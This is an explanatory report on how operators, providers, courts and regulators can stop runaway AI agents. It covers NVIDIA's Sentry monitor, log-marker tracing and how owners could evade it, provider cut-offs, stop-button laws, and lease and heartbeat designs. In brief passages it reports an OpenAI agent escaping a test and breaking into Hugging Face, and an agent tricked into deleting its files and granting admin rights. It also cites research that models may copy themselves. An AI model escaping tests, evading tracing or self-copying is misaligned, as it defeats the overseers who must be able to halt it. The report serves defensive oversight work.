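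NVIDIA's design has two layers, OpenShell and Sentry. The agent runs on the server's main processor inside OpenShell, a software enclosure. According to a companion post by NVIDIA (2026), a supervisor outside the enclosure checks each outgoing request and controls the agent's access to credentials. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles the server's network traffic. NVIDIA calls this a separate trust domain, meaning that an intruder who controls the main processor does not control Sentry.

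The BlueField processor is also the agent's only path to its model. According to NVIDIA (2026), Sentry uses this position in several ways:

- It decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against the rules.
- It inspects the server's memory to see whether the agent's software still matches the approved version.
- AI models classify the agent's messages to detect changes in its behaviour.
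- It keeps records in a form that reveals tampering.

NVIDIA says Sentry can isolate the agent "within milliseconds" if it breaks a rule. The purchasing agent makes a tool call every three seconds, so Sentry could isolate it before its next call. But that figure doesn't include the time Sentry needs to detect a problem, and it might not detect every problem. An order for 40 crates of seals from an approved supplier, placed with the approved tool, might break no rule. NVIDIA's posts give no test results for how many harmful actions Sentry catches or how many harmless agents it stops.

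Sentry moves trust to whoever administers the separate processor, which could be the operator or a cloud company. Because Sentry decrypts the traffic, that administrator could read everything the agent sends to the model. The pump firm could not install Sentry for its current agent because the agent's loop runs at the lab. It could only ask whether the lab uses something similar.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* that the system went on sale in October and that the banks BBVA and Santander are exploring it. Pogorelec also reports NVIDIA's claim that a connection to the business software company ServiceNow lets firms revoke an agent's access in both software and hardware within seconds.

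### Finding out whose agent it is

A provider can stop an agent only if it knows which one to stop. A supplier flooded with orders by an agent may not know who runs it or which lab's model it uses. The lab has the agent's session in its logs but has no reason to look for it among millions of others.

In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its test. Nobody knew these were the same event until the investigations connected. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to step in.

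Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make that link:

1. The supplier reports the agent to an authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts a unique marker, for example the made-up reference code RMA-7T4Q19, into a message that the agent will read.
3. The agent passes the message to its model, so the code enters the lab's logs.
4. The body asks each lab to search its logs for the code in a narrow period around that moment.
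5. The lab that finds it can warn, slow down or suspend the account, or disclose the owner through legal process.

A malicious owner could defeat this by rewriting every message before the model sees it. For such cases the researchers use markers made of meaning instead of exact words, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic and a way of speaking. The body secretly picks *k* properties from a list of *n*, and the lab reports a match if a session contains at least *m* of them. An owner who knows the list but not the choice can be sure of escaping only by removing

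*n* − *m* + 1

properties from everything the agent reads. In their test with conversations, *n* was 30. If the body picks 5, there are 142,506 possible choices. If 3 of the 5 are enough for a match, the owner has to remove 28 of the 30 properties. The researchers chose properties that the agent needs for its task, so an agent that never sees them works badly.

Chocron and colleagues report that exact codes allow near-perfect detection when the owner does not try to evade it, and that meaning-based markers allow robust detection when the owner does. They tested the method on 200,000 synthetic conversations, on web pages, and on an agent that attempted 15 hacking exercises. The results are promising, but the researchers built the test logs themselves, and a live service with millions of customers may be harder to search.

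The method also needs an honest lab that keeps logs linked to accounts and doesn't warn the owner. Logs aren't always available, since OpenAI, according to Ansari, keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default but lets approved customers choose to have none kept. The body must also get its marker to the agent, which is easy if the agent answers messages but hard if nobody can predict where it will go next.

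A successful trace ends at an account. If the agent's owner buys model access through a router, that account may be the router's. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that identity systems can show that somebody technically authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for it.

### When a provider should act

A provider's ability to stop an agent matters most when the operator can't or won't stop it. The operator may be asleep, locked out by an outage, or careless enough to have deployed the agent without monitoring. If the operator is malicious, only someone else will stop the agent. Chocron and colleagues cite two cases with malicious operators: an espionage campaign against about thirty targets that ran on Anthropic's coding agent, and a single attacker who used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into several Mexican government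 bodies.

The main argument against providers stopping agents themselves is that, at their scale, even a good detector makes many mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab hosts a million agents and 100 of them need stopping on a given day. Its detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It then flags 99 harmful agents and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the lab stops every agent it flags, firms lose about ten working agents for each harmful one stopped.

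Wrongly stopping the pump firm's agent delays some deliveries, but the same mistake could do serious harm if the agent manages a hospital's oxygen supplies. A provider that sees only login requests or traffic volumes cannot tell which kind of agent it is stopping. The harm is greater when a stop also cuts off others who depend on the same service. When Google Cloud's automated system wrongly suspended Railway in May 2026, it also took down the programs of Railway's customers.

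These problems favour narrow, reversible interruptions to service. A lab that suspects a runaway agent can pause the session, alert the operator and keep the transcript. If the suspicion is wrong, the operator loses an hour. Suspending the whole account makes more sense when the evidence suggests that the operator itself is responsible.

### Cut-offs for political and commercial reasons

A provider can also cut off a customer for reasons unrelated to any fault in the customer's software. Microsoft did so, or came close to it, three times in 2025:

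- **The International Criminal Court.** In May, the Associated Press reported that the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on Khan. Microsoft confirmed that the process had ended with the sanctioned official's disconnection from its services, but said it had never stopped serving the court itself.
- **Nayara Energy.** In July, Microsoft suspended services to this Indian oil refiner, which Russia's Rosneft partly owns, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. It said it was talking to the European Union about keeping them running.
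- **Israel's defence ministry.** In September, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content.

The first two cases show how a government can act through a provider. Microsoft had no complaint of its own against the prosecutor or the refiner, but it had to deal with sanctions. In the third case, the company enforced its own terms. Someone who approves of one of these decisions may object to another, though the provider used the same kind of power in each.

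None of the three was an attempt to stop an AI agent, but a similar cut-off aimed at a firm could briefly leave its agent running with nobody in control. If the pump firm used Microsoft for its logins and office suite, and Microsoft suddenly suspended the firm's account, the duty manager would lose her sign-in and her alerts. The agent runs at the lab, so it could keep ordering until its token expired.

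A provider can gain leverage over its customers without suspending any of them. A customer that would need months to replace its lab may accept a higher price or a new condition, or avoid criticising the lab in public, because the lab could suspend its access.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A court dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense concerns a provider's power over its models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude, and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals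 court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Morse (2026) explains in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the appeals court based its ruling on a law about security in federal purchasing, which it read as allowing the department to exclude Anthropic immediately on urgent national security grounds.

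Press Rundown reports that the majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. A military that depends on a model has reason to worry if an outside company can change or withhold it. But most labs that host or update their own models have some ability to do this, and the same ability lets them stop a dangerous agent.

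On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the secretary did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, also criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

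The petition still appeared to be undecided on 20 November, so the designation stood. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In this dispute, the department refused to let a supplier limit how the military uses a model, while Anthropic objects that a company can lose government business for refusing the government's terms. A lab that expects to lose business this way may hesitate to restrict a powerful customer, even one whose agents are doing harm.

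### Agents that no provider can stop

A customer can escape the lab's influence by using a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. If the pump firm ran such a model on a computer in its own office, no lab could suspend the agent and no cloud company could switch off its server. The tracing method would also fail, because there would be no lab logs. Chocron and colleagues exclude these agents from their study and acknowledge that an owner can evade the method by using them.

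Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about the other controls. A model on a private machine has no shared point where an outsider can monitor it, and people who retrain an open model can remove its built-in safeguards. Some networks split a single request among computers in several countries, so each machine handles only a fragment. Ansari sees controls on the chips themselves as the fallback for models on private machines. NVIDIA's architecture also supports desktop computers, but a malicious owner has no reason to install it.

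Blycha and colleagues also warn, citing Anthropic's research of October 2026, that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to data centres. Anyone who switched off such an agent would then have to find its copies.

Running the model on the owner's computer removes only some of the providers, though. The purchasing agent would still need an internet connection, a login at each supplier and a way to pay. An internet company could cut off the whole office, and a bank could block the payments. Each supplier could refuse the agent's orders, but it would have to recognise the problem from those orders alone. Even then, the agent could buy from the others. An agent that works only on files on the owner's computer needs none of these companies, and only someone with access to that computer can stop it.

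## What do laws and standards require?

No AI law in force in the EU, the UK or the United States in December 2026 appears to require the pump firm to have a kill switch for its purchasing agent. Stricter rules would apply, now or within two years, if the agent ranked job applicants or moved money for a bank. To be useful in an emergency, a stop must exist, work when a provider is down, and be tested regularly. None of the rules described below requires all three.

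### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to let a person interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, which must allow the system "to come to a halt in a safe state". (The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the operator the "deployer". Here, "provider" keeps its earlier meaning.)

The National Law Review (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An agent that ranked job applicants for the pump firm would probably count as high-risk, but buying shaft seals is not on the list.

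Even for those uses, the button is not compulsory yet. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Operators often move an agent to a newer model, so whether an existing agent has to comply may depend on whether that counts as a significant change.

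Operators also have duties, which start on the same dates. Under Article 26, they must monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. If an operator has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, the operator must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities.

The Act is vaguer about whether the stop must work when a provider fails. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults in themselves and their surroundings, but it mentions backups only as an option. Article 9 is firmer about testing, and requires developers to test that a system meets the Act's requirements, including the stop, before they put it on the market. The operator does not have to repeat the test later or try it with the identity provider offline.

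*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on halting AI systems, points out that the Act also leaves "safe state" undefined. If the pump firm's agent halts after placing an order but before recording it, it may place the order again when it restarts. No public authority can press the stop button either. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but that would affect all the model's customers, not just the one misbehaving agent.

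The duty to provide the stop button can also move to a company that is poorly placed to build it. Suppose the pump firm adapts the lab's general-purpose agent to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, the firm may become the system's legal "provider" and have to provide the stop button, even though the lab still runs the model and the loop. The lab must then give the firm the technical access the firm can reasonably expect, unless the lab had ruled out high-risk uses.

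Article 25 also requires the developer of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and services to agree in writing on the information, access and help the developer needs to comply with the Act. Perez objects that this does not settle what these companies must do for one another when the system has to stop. A developer could reply that the Act requires the stop button, so the agreement must cover whatever access the button needs. The July amendments strengthen that argument a little, because they add fines for companies that break these duties to cooperate.

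### AI rules in other countries

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, and only three of those target systems in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and Vietnam's AI law.

The Korean and Vietnamese rules are already in force. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no dedicated body is responsible for it. Since March 2026, companies in Vietnam have had to respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and state agencies can also order a suspension.

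In the United States, NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations have working mechanisms to disengage or deactivate an AI system that misbehaves. It separately recommends contingency plans for failures in high-risk data or AI systems supplied by outside companies. An operator could follow both recommendations without checking whether its off switch depends on one of those companies.

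NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in early 2026, is a programme of research and standards work, not a set of requirements. For its related project on agent identity, NIST asked the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. It also asked for evidence on how to undo an agent's unwanted actions. In mid-2026 the identity project was still at that stage and had set no standard for how fast a revocation should take effect.

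Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, limiting the tools it can reach, and designing ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline. It also advises organisations to agree with their outside suppliers who is responsible for what. As with NIST's advice, the pump firm could do all this and still have an off switch that stops working when its identity provider goes down.

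### Rules on outside suppliers in finance

Financial regulators have dealt with dependence on outside technology companies in much more detail. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies since January 2025. It covers the pump firm's bank but not the pump firm itself.

Suppose the bank has an agent that releases payments, with the same kinds of provider as the purchasing agent. DORA requires the bank to:

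- keep a register of its contracts for outside technology services, including important subcontractors
- assess whether it relies too heavily on one supplier
- prepare and test exit plans for services that support its critical or important functions
- test its continuity plans at least once a year, including a switch to backup systems

The register could reveal some hidden dependencies, such as one company providing both the staff's logins and the agent's tokens. But it links suppliers to the bank's business functions, such as payments, so the bank would probably see the danger only if it also asked which suppliers it relies on to stop the agent.

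Exit plans are of little use in an emergency because they are meant for leaving a supplier gradually. For important services, a bank's contract must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves elsewhere. This protects the bank from suddenly losing the service, but a duty manager trying to stop a runaway agent wants the service to end at once.

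Article 9 of DORA comes closest to requiring a kill switch. It requires financial companies to design network connections that they can cut instantly to keep trouble from spreading. Cutting them would stop the payment agent if it reached the payment system through the bank's own network. If the agent and its payment tool both ran at outside companies, the agent might keep running, and the bank's staff could lose access to the controls.

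EU supervisors also oversee critical technology providers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, names 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Cloudflare or Okta. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial companies to suspend their use of a listed provider's service. They can do this only after the provider has failed to deal with risks that supervisors identified, so the process is too slow to stop a runaway agent.

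The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", and the Treasury designated the first four in July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists them as the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Regulators began overseeing them on 13 July. Each company must map what its important services depend on and test whether it can keep disruption to those services tolerable when something goes badly wrong.

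These rules can help an operator indirectly, because a stop command works only if the operator's providers are working. But how much they help depends on what a provider counts as disruption. If a provider tested only whether its customers' services kept running, it would pass during an outage like Cloudflare's in September 2025, even if no customer could withdraw an agent's permissions.

AI labs may come under the UK regime later. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026), Parliament's Treasury Committee thinks the government may need to designate specific AI companies as their use in finance grows. But HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) reports that the Treasury intends to designate "only a small number" of providers.

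### Court orders to halt an agent

A court can order a company to stop an agent even if no AI law requires a stop button. Suppose the purchasing agent floods a supplier with purchase orders and the supplier goes to court. Several companies run parts of the agent, so the judge has to decide which of them to order to stop it.

Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent, none of which stops everything:

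| Place | What may continue after a halt there | Who controls it for the pump firm |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Instructions it has already issued | The lab |
| The agent's connections to tools | Attempts to use another tool or route | The firm, through its cloud company and its tunnel |
| The server that runs the agent's loop | A copy of the loop started elsewhere | The lab |
| The servers that run the model | The loop, with tool calls under way | The lab |
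| The chips | Work on other machines | The chip maker or a regulator, if the chips have a remote control |
| The power supply | Orders already sent | The data centre or its electricity company |

A court order against the lab would reach three of the six places because the lab hosts the loop. If the pump firm ran the loop itself, the judge would have to bind both companies to reach the same three. In either case, another supplier could still process an order already in its queue.

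In US federal courts, an injunction binds the parties to the case, their employees and agents (people or companies that represent them, not AI systems), and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. A cloud company that only hosts the ordering tool could argue that it is not acting in concert with the pump firm. The safest order would therefore name the firm, the lab and the cloud company, and require the firm to tell every supplier with unfinished work to cancel it.

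Perez describes several earlier cases that suggest what might help or go wrong:

- **One company that controls access for many.** In the *Google Spain* case of 2014, the EU's highest court required Google to remove certain links from searches for a person's name, so the person did not have to pursue every website. A lab or cloud company could be a similar point of control for an agent.
- **An unknown owner.** An English court granted an injunction against unidentified people who were spreading stolen private images. Someone harmed by an agent whose owner is unknown might obtain a similar order, but would still have to find a company able to carry it out.
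- **An order that is too narrow.** In 2010, a US court blocked a government ban on deepwater drilling. The government withdrew the ban and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court held that the order covered only the original ban. By analogy, an order that names one agent might not cover its replacement.
- **A defendant that controls the details.** A court ordered Apple to allow links to outside payment pages in apps. Apple allowed them, but charged a commission and added a warning screen that the court found was meant to put users off. A lab could likewise comply with the wording of a stop order and leave much of the agent's work running.

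Courts are also slow. Perez used two AI models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI, and found that in about 80% nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Courts accounted for 41 of the 241 stops, companies' own decisions for 76, government agencies for 58, platforms and cloud companies for 34, and automatic cut-offs for 32.

Perez found that a lack of legal authority was the usual obstacle across all the incidents where a stop was possible but missing. For autonomous systems, however, the obstacle was a lack of technical means in 30 of 35 cases. This is weak evidence about AI agents like the pump firm's, because only six of those 30 cases involved software agents and most of the others involved vehicles or robots. The database also contains few harms that somebody quietly prevented, so it probably understates how often stops succeed.

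Government orders can be faster than court orders, but they can also stop more than they are meant to. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. An American firm running an agent on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model, even though the order was only about foreign nationals. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July.

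To deal with both problems, Perez proposes giving a government agency, rather than a court, a new emergency power. The agency could order cloud companies, model hosts and the gateways between agents and tools to interrupt specified agent activity when serious harm is imminent. Each order would include reasons and conditions for a restart, and would expire after a short time unless the agency renewed it. The companies involved could get a prompt review. Before deployment, they would also agree on a plan for stopping the agent together.

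Such a power would need strong protection against impostors. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. A government could also misuse the power against a company it dislikes, so the time limit and the review are important.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large AI developers to be able to shut their systems down. It would also let the homeland security secretary order them to do so after a serious incident. Congress has not passed the bill, and these orders would not apply to the cloud companies or gateways that an agent also relies on.

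General law may require a way to stop an agent even where AI law does not. Blycha and colleagues argue that agents' harmful mistakes are now foreseeable, so a responsible director could not approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. They also point to a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, which will test whether the company's safeguards were adequate. If courts accept the argument about directors, the pump firm could have a legal duty to its suppliers to maintain a working kill switch, but it might not learn of that duty until they sued.

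### Between the AI rules and the supplier rules

| Rule | Must a stop exist? | Must it work when a provider is down? | Must someone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Yes | Only in general terms; backups are optional | Yes, the developer, before sale |
| DORA | Only for network connections | No, but the bank needs continuity plans | No, but the bank must test those plans yearly |
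| UK critical third parties regime | No | No, but the provider must limit disruption to its service | No, but the provider must test its own resilience |

The AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems, but it barely covers the outside companies that stopping them depends on. Finance rules cover those companies in detail, mainly to keep services running. Both sets of rules could apply to a bank's lending agent and still leave a gap. Credit assessment is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the agent will generally need a stop button. The bank already has to test how it would cope if a supplier failed, but it could pass that test by showing that it can keep lending while its identity provider is down, even if the same failure would keep its manager from reaching the stop button.

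The bank could close this gap without a new law. DORA already requires the yearly test, and the bank could also use it to try stopping the agent while the identity provider is unavailable.

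## How can an operator build and test a stop that survives a provider's failure?

An operator can prepare for a provider's failure in four steps:

1. List every service that the stop needs, and mark those the agent needs too.
2. Add a way to stop the agent that uses none of them.
3. Decide what the agent may do when it loses contact with the people in charge.
4. Block each provider in turn and check that the stop still works.

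### List what the stop needs

The easiest way to make the list is to watch the duty manager stop a test agent and write down every page, login and device she uses. The list should name services, not just companies, because parts of one company can fail separately. For the pump firm, it might look like this:

| Step | Service it needs | Does the agent need it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the spending | The cloud company's monitoring | No |
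| Receive the alert | The office suite | No |
| Find the console | DNS | Yes |
| Load the console | The CDN | No |
| Sign in | The identity provider | Yes |
| Confirm the sign-in | The mobile network, which delivers a code | No |
| Press stop | The console program at the cloud company | No |
| Interrupt the session | The lab | Yes |
| Withdraw the permission | Cloud IAM's control plane | No, only the data plane |

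If a service marked "no" fails, the agent can keep buying while part of the stop is broken. If a service marked "yes" fails, the agent often halts too, but the manager cannot count on that. In June 2025, for example, Cloudflare's logins failed for people but kept working for programs. The new route should therefore avoid every service on the list.

The mobile network is easy to miss because people rarely think of it as part of the console. The firm should also print the list, since the office suite that stores its documents may fail.

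### Add a route that avoids those services

The pump firm's most independent switch is in its own building, but cutting the tunnel there would stop only the stock checks. To stop orders from there too, the firm could move the ordering tool from the cloud company to a machine in its own server room and keep the only copies of its supplier logins there. Anyone who can reach that machine could then stop new orders by switching it off, even if all six providers are down. The drawback is that the firm's purchases would depend on the office's power and internet connection.

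The local switch cannot reach the agent's loop, which runs at the lab, so the agent could keep planning, running up bills and using any tool outside the building. To end the session, the manager has to reach the lab, perhaps using an access key kept in a safe and a short script that sends the interrupt.

| Route | Works without | Cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the ordering machine | All six providers | The loop at the lab, other tools, orders already sent |
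| Send an interrupt with a stored lab key | The identity provider, the CDN and the console | Work already handed to others, or anything if the lab is unreachable |
| Use an emergency account at the cloud company | The identity provider, the CDN and the office suite | The loop at the lab and tools outside that cloud |
| Send alerts by text message | The office suite | Anything, until somebody acts on the alert |
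| Phone the suppliers and the bank | All six providers | Suppliers that do not answer |

A firm that runs its agent on its own machine has an easier job, because cutting the power also ends the loop.

Someone has to be able to use the local switch on a Sunday. The firm could give the night guard printed instructions, but a stranger could then phone and pretend to be the duty manager. Perez argues that a stop needs reliable authentication for this reason. At the pump firm, a false stop only delays some seals, so the guard could act after a simple check, such as calling the manager back. Restarting the agent should require a stricter check.

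### Emergency accounts

An emergency account is a login that an organisation keeps for times when nobody can use the normal one. Administrators often call it a "break-glass" account, after the glass that people break to pull a fire alarm. Microsoft recommends at least two for its Entra ID service, and most of its advice would suit other providers:

- The accounts belong to the service itself and do not rely on an outside identity provider.
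- They use a different login method from the administrators' normal one, such as a physical security key instead of a phone app.
- They are exempt from any policy that could block a sign-in, and their keys do not expire from disuse.
- Staff store the keys in fireproof safes in separate places.
- Every use sends an alert to the other administrators.

These accounts help when a phone network or an outside identity provider fails, but they are part of Entra ID, so they presumably don't help when Entra ID itself is down. AWS's "emergency access" setup has a similar limit, which isn't obvious from its name. According to AWS, it lets staff in when AWS's own central login service fails, but it still needs the customer's outside identity provider. To get in without that provider, a customer needs the separate "break-glass" setup.

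An operator with a working login may still be unable to connect. AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails*, a guide to emergency logins for a service that runs customers' programs, warns that operators most often forget the network connection. For example, a duty manager at home might have the right key but be unable to reach the service because the firm's remote-access software checks her login with the failed identity provider.

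AWS reports that an unnamed payments company tested this design in more than 50 AWS accounts and then reorganised them without locking anyone out. The company chose the date and had tested every account beforehand, so this is better evidence that testing works than that the design would work in a sudden outage.

An emergency account also gives an intruder another way in. Microsoft's accounts hold the most powerful role in the organisation because they are meant to repair a lockout, but stopping one agent takes far less power. The pump firm could create a separate account that can only disable the agent, so anyone who stole its key could halt purchases but not make any.

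### Stop the agent without changing its permissions

AWS designs its services for static stability, which means that a system keeps working as before when something it depends on fails. According to AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones*, the drawback is that the system may miss updates during the failure, including deletions. It could therefore miss the removal of an agent's permission.

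AWS therefore advises customers not to rely on control planes in an emergency. AWS's *Appendix A* recommends giving an emergency user all its permissions and keys in advance and locking the keys in a vault, because adding administrator permissions once an emergency starts would depend on IAM's control plane. According to AWS's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1*, that control plane is in Northern Virginia, even for customers whose servers are in Europe.

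This lets the duty manager sign in, but she still has to stop the agent. If she does so by removing its permission, she needs the same control plane to save the change, so she could sign in and then get an error.

The firm can avoid this by preparing a switch that is ordinary data. The ordering tool reads a record before each order and continues only if the record contains the word "run". To stop the agent, the manager changes the word to "stop". If the tool is in the server room, the record can be a file on the same machine. If the tool stays in the cloud, the record can be a database entry, which she can change through the data plane. Preparing such a record costs almost nothing, unlike the spare servers that AWS recommends for keeping a service running.

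The database can fail too, as AWS's did in October 2025, so the firm has to decide what the tool does when it cannot read the record.

### Leases

A lease is permission that lapses unless someone or something renews it at short intervals. A revocation has to reach the ordering tool before it works, but a lease can lapse without a message because the tool only has to check its own clock.

Suppose the ordering machine accepts orders only while it has a valid 10-minute lease, and a small program renews the lease every 3 minutes:

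- **After renewals stop**, the lease has between 7 and 10 minutes left. At 20 tool calls a minute, the agent can make at most 200 more calls, and 170 on average.
- **After a brief fault**, the agent keeps working, because the lease survives two missed renewals in a row. If 1% of renewals fail at random, three in a row will fail about once in six years.
- **During a long outage**, the agent is idle nearly all the time. If an outage like AWS's in October 2025 blocked the renewals for its full 14.5 hours, the agent would be unable to order for at least 14 hours and 20 minutes.

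A lease protects the firm only against failures that stop the renewals. If the program that renews the lease runs beside the ordering machine and contacts no outside service, it will keep renewing while the manager is locked out. It should instead use the manager's route, signing in through the identity provider and loading the console through the CDN. It should also sign in the way a person does, because with the kind of login that programs use, it would have kept renewing throughout Cloudflare's June 2025 outage.

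This would halt the agent often, because the manager's route could be down for about 52 hours a year. The firm could avoid many of these halts by letting the program renew the lease whenever at least one tested route works, such as the local switch with a guard on duty.

Short-lived tokens work like leases, though each refresh adds a delay, as *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes.

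### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a short signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, uses heartbeats to stop agents that work for another agent. Deochake calls the agent that hands out the work the parent and the others its children. The system works like this:

1. The parent signs a heartbeat every 10 seconds with its private key.
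2. Each child attaches a recent heartbeat to every request and signs the request with its own key.
3. The service that receives the request checks both signatures and the age of the heartbeat. The maximum age is 30 seconds.
4. To stop all the children, the operator shuts down the parent. The last heartbeat soon becomes too old, and services refuse the children's requests.

The service needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can make the check when it is cut off from the identity provider. The longest that a child can keep acting after the parent stops is

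*A* + *h* + *ε*

where *A* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, *h* is the interval between heartbeats and *ε* is the error in the clocks. The interval counts because the service measures age in whole intervals. With accurate clocks, the limit is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, and Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

Deochake also tested the system with five working agents, using shorter time settings and a 20-second limit. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds after their parent stopped, and their tokens still had almost an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. The agents made about four calls a second in both tests, so the reduction came from cutting them off sooner. In a larger test, shutting down the top agent cut off all 48 agents below it within 16 seconds.

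Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement, comparing 40 seconds with a token that lasts one hour. Compared with a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold. Deochake tested the design on one workstation with simulated network faults and has not yet tried it across real data centres.

The system also depends on some conditions:

- **Accurate clocks.** If a service's clock is 30 seconds slow, children can act for up to 70 seconds. If it is more than 30 seconds fast, the service refuses even fresh heartbeats.
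- **A safe key.** Someone who steals the parent's private key can keep making heartbeats after the operator shuts the parent down. Deochake recommends keeping the key in protected hardware.
- **Cooperation.** Every service has to add the check. The pump firm can add it to its own ordering tool but probably cannot persuade its suppliers to do so.

If the parent program ran at the lab, the pump firm would also depend on the lab to shut the agent down. The firm should send the heartbeats from a program it controls.

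Another design, *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), puts a gate in front of cloud systems and has it check for revocations every five seconds. In tests, revocations took effect within 5.2 seconds. When the testers cut the gate off from the revocation service, it refused every request once its stored information had expired.

| Setup | Longest the agent can act after contact ends | Calls at 20 a minute | Time halted in a 5-minute outage | Time halted in a 14.5-hour outage |
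|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-minute lease, renewed every 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 200 | None | At least 14 hours 20 minutes |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds, maximum age 30 seconds | 40 seconds | 13 | At least 4 minutes 20 seconds | More than 14 hours 29 minutes |
| Revocation check every 5 seconds | About 5 seconds | 2 | Nearly all of it | Nearly all of it |

All three setups halt the agent for almost all of a long outage. They differ mainly in short outages, so an operator should choose the interval by weighing how many calls it can tolerate after a stop against the brief faults it wants the agent to work through.

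### Should the agent halt when contact is lost?

A service that cannot check an agent's permission cannot tell whether the operator has just revoked it. Deochake argues that the service should then fail closed, meaning it should refuse the agent's request, because a rogue agent can do irreversible harm. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, make the same choice for agents that rewrite their own software. If the network fails, their system holds or refuses each action until it has current evidence that the agent may act.

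But an abrupt halt can also do harm. Deochake acknowledges that, with the recommended settings, a healthy group of agents would freeze after 40 seconds without heartbeats, and calls this unacceptable for critical work.

Failing closed also lets anyone who can block the connection stop the agent. An attacker who blocked the pump firm's heartbeats could keep its purchases halted without stealing a password. Deochake's design prevents such an attacker from gaining any authority, but leaves attacks on the network's availability to other defences.

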